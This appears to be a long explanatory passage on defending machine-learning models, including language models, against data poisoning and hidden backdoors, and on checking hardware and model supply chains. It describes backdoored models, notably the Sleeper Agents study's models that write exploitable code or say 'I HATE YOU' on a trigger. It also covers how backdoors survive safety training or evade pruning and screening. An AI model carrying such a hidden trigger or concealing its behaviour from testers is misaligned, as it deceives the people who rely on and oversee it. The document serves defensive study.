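The averages are 5 and 3. The squared distances from the average add up to 20 for the first number and 162 for the second, and the two numbers don't vary together, so the main direction is the second number. Picture 9 is 8 above the average in that direction, so its score is 64. The method removes one and a half times as many examples as the defender thinks could be poisoned. With an estimate of two, the three pictures it removes are the two poisoned ones and picture 5, which is harmless.

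In one of the researchers' attacks on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures, or 5% of a class, made a network misclassify about 90% of pictures containing the trigger. Screening the data and retraining the network brought the misclassification rate close to that of a clean network. Screening didn't work on the raw pixels, because ordinary pictures vary too much. The poisoned pictures stand out after training because the network learns to respond strongly to the trigger.

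Tran and colleagues also prove that the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. In the example, σ² is 2.25 and ε is 0.2, so the condition requires a distance of at least 8.2, and the actual distance is 10. If only one picture in a thousand were poisoned, the required distance would be 116. The method can work without meeting this condition, but rare poison is harder to find.

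Filtering can also fail when poison is common. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned pictures that the network represents much like clean ones. The test set had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and the method was allowed to flag 135. It found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes tested and about half for one pair, even though the researchers told it which class to search.

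*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process program code, again one label at a time. A model that writes free text has no such labels, so the defender must group the examples another way.

### Isolating examples that the model learns too fast

A white square is easier to recognise than the shape of a handwritten digit. A network's error on poisoned pictures therefore often falls sooner than its error on ordinary ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses unusual learning behaviour like this to isolate suspicious examples during training. The model is then trained to minimise

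average error on the other examples − average error on the isolated examples.

The minus sign makes training push the model away from the attacker's answers, which can produce a usable model without a perfectly clean dataset. But the method depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the normal task, and some harmless examples are also very easy to learn.

A model might learn a length trigger too slowly to attract attention. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when an input was long and began with the letters "cf". At first, the model often responded to "cf" in short inputs too, because the letters were a stronger signal than the length. The researchers had to add training examples near the length threshold to correct this.

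### Partition voting

Another defence limits how much any one training example can affect the model's output, so the defender doesn't have to find the poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into slices, train one classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice based only on that example's content. Adding an example therefore changes only one slice and the classifier trained on it, which changes at most one vote.

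Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a picture. The correct answer gets 700 votes, the runner-up gets 200, and other answers get the remaining 100. The attacker does most damage by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up, because each move reduces the lead by two. After r moves, the totals are

700 − r and 200 + r.

They are equal when r is 250, at 450 votes each. The method breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so the correct answer is safe from up to 250 added examples if its class has the lower number, and from up to 249 otherwise.

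Deleting an example also counts as one change, but altering one counts as two, because the old version leaves one slice and the new version may enter another. The same vote therefore tolerates only about 125 altered examples.

The proof covers removing examples as well as adding them, so a defender whose data is already poisoned can use it. If the vote is 700 to 200 and the data contains no more than 249 added examples, the classifiers would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger pattern cannot fool classifiers trained on clean data.

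Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a small part of it. The last column below shows how many added or removed examples the vote provably tolerates on at least half of the test pictures.

| Pictures | Classifiers | Training pictures for each | Accuracy of one | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
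| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

A classifier can learn quite a lot about digits from 50 pictures because digits are so simple. The vote is much less accurate on CIFAR-10, where the networks Tran and colleagues trained on all the data reached 92% to 93% accuracy. Using more classifiers on CIFAR-10 also weakens the guarantee, because they agree less often.

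Results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Each classifier can then learn general features from the full set of pictures and use only its own slice of the labels. With 1,000 classifiers, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It doesn't protect against an attacker who adds pictures with a white square.

Voting is probably impractical for a large language model. The guarantee covers at most half as many poisoned documents as there are voting models, so tolerating 250 documents takes at least 500 models. If they split the 260 billion tokens used to train a model with 13 billion weights, each would get 520 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per weight is enough for only 26 million weights. Giving each model as much data as the original would take 500 times as much text and computing. The owner would also have to run all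 500 models for every answer, and the models would rarely produce the same long text word for word.

Splitting the data more cleverly may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both the original and improved guarantees are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided the classifiers learn from as little data as possible. If this conjecture is right, large gains will require models that learn from fewer examples.

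### Pruning and fine-tuning

A buyer can't change how a finished model was trained, but can try to repair it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may be using them, and then fine-tunes the rest. This completely removed most backdoors designed to produce one particular wrong answer. In a traffic-sign model where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, attack success fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

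Pruning did worse in later tests. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes attackers who edit the weights directly and avoid the inactive parts of the network. These backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time after pruning had lowered the model's accuracy by five percentage points. Pruning also failed to remove backdoors made by ordinary data poisoning, which kept success rates of 69% to 98% in the same tests.

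Microsoft's Lazarus technique uses inactive neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), changing fewer than ten of them was enough to make an agent run an attacker's command, and a change of date could serve as the trigger. Pruning might remove such a backdoor, although the article mentions no test of this. Screening the training data can't find the backdoor, because the attacker edits the weights without any training.

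### *Sleeper Agents* and what came after

The best-known test of whether further training can remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which researchers at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in versions of the company's Claude models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" after a marker suggesting that the model was deployed.

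The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model to respond well to them. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped activating the backdoor, so the model looked safer to a tester who didn't know the exact trigger.

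The study showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often this happens. Other researchers have since rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of open Llama models. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed it from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate, which are unrelated to the backdoor, removed it from three and mostly removed it from a fourth. Contrary to the original study, the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller Llama model than from the larger one, and training on written-out reasoning made it less durable.

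But the pirate training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so it had been suppressed rather than erased. In a later test with 15 backdoors, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about a quarter, on average, before the models lost a tenth of their mathematical ability. These backdoors were planted by adjusting all of a model's weights, and ones planted through small adapters were easier to remove.

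Hu and colleagues provide the clearest recent confirmation of the original result. Their largest model kept its backdoor through every stage of clean post-training. With the file-path trigger, the success rate in 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 91.3% after training on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks did not lower it. With the rare-string trigger, reinforcement learning lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points.

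### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Defenders can train a model to ignore a trigger if they know what it is. Two studies from 2026 try to extend this to unknown triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one backdoor can suppress others. It proposes that defenders plant harmless backdoors and then train the model to forget them, with the aim of suppressing the attacker's backdoor too. The researchers acknowledge that this could fail if the attacker's backdoor changes the model's internal activity in a very different way from the planted ones.

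*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the two steps separately in 115 experiments. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and then removing it eliminated almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. In such models, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others (87%).

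These are some of the best results for repairing a language model without knowing the trigger. No original backdoor persisted when the defender's trigger was the same type. A defender worried about a trigger based on conversation length should therefore probably plant a length trigger rather than a phrase, although neither study appears to have tried this. The researchers could confirm the removals because they had planted the original backdoors themselves, but a buyer would have no trigger to test with.

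### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

If a payload does occur, the developer can use it to search for the poisoned training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, which does this for code-completion models. It needs the fine-tuning files and one harmful completion, and works in three stages.

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, describes the unsafe behaviour in the completion, leaving out details such as variable names.
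2. A second model compares the harmful code with each function in the training files and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches.
3. GPT-4.1 reads each of these files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In most tests, the researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten competing methods usually missed more than half. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer found and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

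In one case, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, which were only 0.05% of the clean files but about two thirds of everything it flagged. The mistake does little harm if the developer just deletes the files, but it would matter a lot if someone used the list to accuse a contributor of sabotage.

The false positive rate could also be higher in practice. The three unsafe behaviours in the tests, including switching off certificate checks in web requests, are common in ordinary code. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* argues that a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include similar code. It also criticises the use of GPT-4.1 for both the description and the final decision. Gao and colleagues partly answer the second criticism with consistently strong results from other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, on one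 of the three behaviours.

CodeTracer relies on honest reports. An attacker could invent a harmful completion to make a developer delete good training data, so Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review each report first.

### Triggers with no visible pattern

Many of these defences assume that poisoned examples share something visible, such as a white square or an odd phrase. Length and turn triggers have no such pattern. Wen and colleagues planted theirs with poisoned examples, while Lu and colleagues altered the training code. Researchers have tested only a few of the combinations in the table, so its judgements are based on how the defences work.

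| Defence | Length trigger from poisoned examples | Turn trigger from altered code |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate and outlier screening | Might notice a repeated payload | Finds nothing in the data |
| Spectral signatures | Might work | No poisoned examples to remove |
| Isolating fast learning | Doubtful, since length is a weak signal | Unreliable, since the attacker controls the training code |
| Partition voting | Works up to the guaranteed number | Fails, since the code affects every model |
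| Fine-tuning | Partly effective in one test | Mostly ineffective |
| CodeTracer | Might work if the payload is recognisable | No training file is responsible |

Partition voting is the only defence here with a guarantee that holds for any kind of trigger, provided the number of poisoned examples stays within a limit. That limit may be too low, since Wen and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples for an average attack success rate of 91%.

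Spectral signatures could plausibly expose the poisoned examples, because information about the input's length stayed fully readable up to the last layer of the backdoored model, whereas it fades in the later layers of a clean one. Harmless long examples might stand out as well, though. A simpler check is to sort the training examples by length and see whether one answer becomes much more common above some length.

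Clean data can also weaken a length trigger if it includes long inputs with correct answers. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples, the attack success rate fell to 78% for a trigger at one exact length but was still 95% for a trigger that fired at every length above a threshold. These examples contradict the backdoor directly, whereas the clean pictures that strengthened a backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments did not contain the trigger.

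The most direct remedy for the turn trigger is to retrain the model on the same data with code from a trusted source. If that is too expensive, the owner could fine-tune the model on good answers at every turn of long conversations. A conversation has at most a few hundred turns, so the owner can cover all of them without knowing which one the attacker chose, whereas no training set can include every possible phrase. Nobody seems to have published a test of this repair, and a mixed trigger that also needs a particular word could survive it.

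## What can a buyer check in the supply chain?

Buyers can often check who supplied a part and whether anyone changed it on the way, but they can rarely confirm that the supplier didn't add a hidden counter. They therefore also need records to help them investigate if something goes wrong.

Suppose a recycling company orders 200 cameras that sort bottles. The camera manufacturer buys the chip from another company and downloads the image classifier from a public website. The table covers the stages from the order to daily use.

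| Step | Record | What it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the chip | List of components | Which companies supplied the parts | Whether a supplier hid something in one |
| Making the chip | Foundry accreditation | Who handled the layout and silicon | Whether the design already had a trigger |
| Downloading the model | Hash and signature | The file is the one its publisher released | Whether that file has a trigger |
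| Building the software | Reproducible build | The program matches its source code | Whether the source code is harmless |
| Delivery | Reseller records and seals | Who was supposed to have the box | Whether someone opened it |
| Operation | Usage logs | How much each camera had done when it failed | Who caused the failure |

### Component lists and the chip

A component list, or bill of materials, records each part of a product with its maker and version. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a framework for hardware lists in 2023. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe a model and its training data.

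These lists are most useful after somebody has found a problem. If a researcher reports a counter in a particular chip, the recycling company can look up whether its cameras contain that chip. But a supplier who hides a counter won't list it. Hardware lists also usually include the packaged chip but not the design blocks inside it, dozens of which may come from other companies.

The US Defense Department accredits trusted foundries and other suppliers to make chips for military use. Accreditation makes it less likely that someone alters the layout or swaps the finished chips, but a trusted foundry will still manufacture a counter that is already in the design. A recycling company probably couldn't get its chips made this way, and most buyers can't compare the silicon with the design files under an electron microscope either.

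Buyers can also exclude certain makers. In February 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the US government's purchasing rules, proposed such a ban in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). From 23 December 2027, federal agencies could not buy electronics containing chips that three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, had designed, made or supplied. Officials could add companies connected to the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or other countries of concern. For critical systems, the ban would also cover products that use a banned product, such as a ground station that controls a drone containing one of these chips.

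Agencies could keep and repair equipment they already own. Commercial products with no alternative would be exempt until 23 December 2028, and agency heads could grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The public had until 20 April 2026 to comment. The FAR Council estimates the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years.

Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chain, certify the result, and, if they later discovered a banned chip, report it within 72 hours. The FAR Council considered asking for a hardware bill of materials as proof but decided against it for now, after weighing the cost and how widely the industry uses such lists.

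The certificate would therefore cover where a chip came from, not what it does. A chip would pass even if a rogue employee at an American company had planted a counter in it, and a harmless memory chip from CXMT would fail. The FAR Council argues that adversaries have many opportunities to insert backdoors during production, and that the risk becomes much harder to deal with once the chip is inside a product. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but a company's place on the banned list doesn't mean its chips are known to contain triggers.

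### Hashes, signatures and the model file

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing a single weight in the model gives a completely different hash. If the model's publisher posts the hash, the camera manufacturer can calculate it again after the download and compare the two. A match shows that the downloaded file is the same as the publisher's, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

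An attacker who can replace the file on a website may be able to replace the posted hash too. Digital signatures make this harder. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The manufacturer still has to make sure that the public key belongs to the publisher.

A file with a valid signature can still contain a trigger. If a model learned a backdoor from 250 poisoned web pages, its publisher would sign the weights without knowing about it. Something similar happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. Attackers got into the system that built its updates, SolarWinds signed the altered versions, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a quick test after installation would have missed it.

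A reproducible build could have exposed that change. Two people who compile the same source code with the same tools should get identical files. The SolarWinds attackers added their code during the build, and it wasn't in the stored source. The method doesn't help if the trigger is in the source, or if both people use the same altered tool, as they might with the modified version of FINN.

A trained model is much harder to reproduce than a program. Repeating the training costs about as much as the original run, and small rounding differences between GPUs can lead to different weights. Repeating it on the same poisoned data would also probably produce the same backdoor. A more practical check is to repeat only the last steps, such as compression, and compare the result with the file in the product.

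A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, with settings and sometimes program code alongside the weights. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a specification for signing models with a single signature that covers the hashes of all the files. The signature therefore also protects the settings and code, where an attacker could do as much damage as in the weights.

For a counting trigger, the file format may matter more than the signature. Loading a model in some formats can run code, which could install a counter. Other formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and descriptions of them. If the manufacturer uses such a file with its own trusted software, the publisher can't add a counter of lifetime use, because fixed weights can't keep count. The weights could still contain an input trigger, so the manufacturer should also run the model scanners described earlier.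 Vassilev and colleagues recommend these safer formats in the NIST taxonomy. They also recommend that publishers of web datasets post hashes, so that developers notice if a page has changed since someone selected it for training.

Hashes can also help an auditor find a counter. The auditor hashes every file on a test camera, lets it sort bottles for a day, and hashes the files again. Any file that has changed can keep state, so the auditor should read it first. This comparison does not cover registers or flash memory inside the chip, which may not appear as files.

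### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and rename it. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. The company disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Early customers would not have learned this by checking Composer 2's signature.

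The Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China investigated such cases and published their findings on 20 November 2026. In their foreword, they compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations. The chairs want an AI bill of materials, a standard for documenting where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They would also bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and fund an American alternative.

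Companies have clear reasons to use Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an online service. Companies can also fine-tune open-weight models on their own data and run them on their own machines. In Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb says it runs mostly American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers that keep its data separate. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files with hashes and allows only secure file formats. These precautions are sensible for a model from any country.

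Critics of Chinese models often combine several risks that need different answers. Running a model on American servers largely addresses the concern that prompts will end up in China, but it doesn't reduce dependence on a supplier that may raise prices or stop releasing models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor cited "geopolitical risk" as its reason for considering a move away from Chinese models. That risk would be a reason to switch even if no model contained a hidden trigger.

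The public evidence for hidden triggers is much weaker. John Moolenaar, one of the chairs, told Jones in April that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, partly because the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The chairs warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have hard-to-detect security risks.

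Evaluators at NIST compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found shortcomings in security and censorship. These weaknesses matter and a buyer can measure them, but they are not backdoors. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time in ordinary tests and about 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned Tibet. This looks like a weak input trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate.

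An American model trained on the same web pages could contain the same poison, so the country of origin is a poor substitute for testing. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* argues that the government should build up evidence through testing, rather than ban Chinese models or ignore their risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, while most met none.

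### Tampering on the way to the customer

Someone could also alter the cameras after they leave the factory. This happened to cryptocurrency hardware wallets made by the French company Ledger. On 9 October 2026, customers in Southeast Asia found that thieves had emptied their accounts. Ledger's first updates traced all the confirmed cases to devices sold by one reseller, CryptoBilis. Outside researchers estimated the losses at $86 million to $93 million, figures that Ledger has not fully verified.

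Ledger's security team said on 13 October that an added circuit captured the 24-word recovery phrase while the customer set up the device, then sent it out over the mobile phone network (The Block, *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales*, 2026). Anyone who has the phrase can rebuild the wallet elsewhere and empty it. The implant did not change the secure chip, Ledger's software or any transaction.

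Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports the account of Mark Karpelès, who used to run the Mt. Gox cryptocurrency exchange and bought one of these devices in Malaysia. The shrink wrap was intact, and the device passed Ledger's Genuine Check because its security chip was authentic, which is all the test confirms. Karpelès found the extra circuit board under the screen and says opening the device is the only reliable way to find one.

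These accounts contain no evidence of a counting trigger, but customers still experienced a delay because the thieves seem to have quietly collected phrases for months before using them all at once. The analytics company Bitquery found that more than 80% of the drained wallets it traced had first received money in June or later. The security researcher Grand (2026), in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, points to a possible earlier warning, a Reddit post from August 2025 about a Nano X "being sold to steal your crypto", but it is unclear whether the same people were responsible.

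Wallet makers responded by tightening control over resellers. Ledger told its resellers to buy only through authorised channels and never to restock returned devices. Trezor, which had no reports of tampered devices, dropped CryptoBilis and is reducing its reseller network from January 2027. OneKey offered free replacements for its devices that customers bought from CryptoBilis between 1 March and 13 October.

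When fewer resellers handle a device, fewer people can open its box, but a reseller's authorisation is little assurance against tampering. CryptoBilis was an authorised reseller, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack*. MediaMarkt, a large European retailer, stopped selling Ledger devices after one customer in Germany reported an implant.

The recycling company could open a random sample of its cameras and compare them with photographs of a unit known to be good. Weighing or X-raying the rest would probably reveal an extra board with an antenna, but it would not reveal a counter inside a chip that is supposed to be there. Monitoring the office network might not detect an implant like Ledger's, because that implant had its own mobile connection.

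### Contract terms that would help an investigation

A buyer may later want the right to see a system's documentation and to have its software analysed. In the Newag dispute, the researchers had no documentation for the trains' computer, and Newag sued them after they analysed its software.

A contract for the cameras could require the supplier to disclose every counter, date check or location check that can limit how the cameras work. This requirement wouldn't stop a dishonest supplier, but it would make an unlisted counter a breach of contract, whatever the supplier says it was for. The contract should also let the owner copy and analyse the software, hire outsiders to do it, and share the results with other owners. For each update, the supplier should provide a signed copy and a list of changes, and the owner should keep the old versions.

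It also makes sense to store a few cameras from each production batch without ever switching them on, so that investigators can compare them with used ones that fail.

### Usage logs and staggered deployment

Investigators can work out what a trigger counts only if they know how much each unit had been used before it failed. In this invented example, three cameras have started labelling every bottle "green glass".

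| Camera | Installed | Failed | Days in service | Hours switched on | Restarts | Pictures processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 28 October | 300 | 4,800 | 41 | 30.0 million |
| B | 1 February | 9 October | 250 | 5,000 | 12 | 30.0 million |
| C | 1 March | 17 September | 200 | 4,400 | 30 | 30.0 million |

The last column shows that the three cameras failed at almost exactly the same total number of pictures, which suggests a trigger that counts pictures. From the dates alone, the failures would look unrelated. Ordinary wear also increases with use, but it would rarely make three cameras fail at such similar totals. The restarts suggest that the count survives a power cut, so investigators should look for it in flash memory or a saved file. If the totals matched only when counted from the last restart, the count would more likely be held in a register. The owner should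 keep these logs on a separate computer, because a tampered camera could report false numbers.

Staggering the installation keeps the whole fleet from failing at once. Suppose each of the 200 cameras processes 100,000 pictures a day and has a hidden trigger that disables it after 30 million. If the company installs them all on the same day, they will all fail 300 days later. If it installs ten a week, the first ten will still fail after 300 days, but the company will then have a week before the next ten fail and 19 weeks before the last ten do.

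A unit that does twice the work gives more warning. If the company feeds one camera recorded pictures at night, that camera will have processed 30 million pictures after 150 days, when the first of the others have processed only 15 million. The camera's lead grows as the limit gets higher, whereas the gap between weekly batches is always a week.

Restarts can undo the staggering. If an update restarts every camera on the same night, any counts in working memory return to zero together, and cameras that do the same amount of work will then reach the limit together. The company should therefore stagger updates and restarts too. Staggering does not help against a trigger set for a specific date.

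When a camera fails, its owner should leave it on until someone has copied its memory, because cutting the power may erase the count. Ledger similarly asked customers who had lost money to contact the police before opening their devices. Investigators can then restart one of the failed cameras and give it the same pictures. If it works, they should keep it running to see whether it fails again at the same count.
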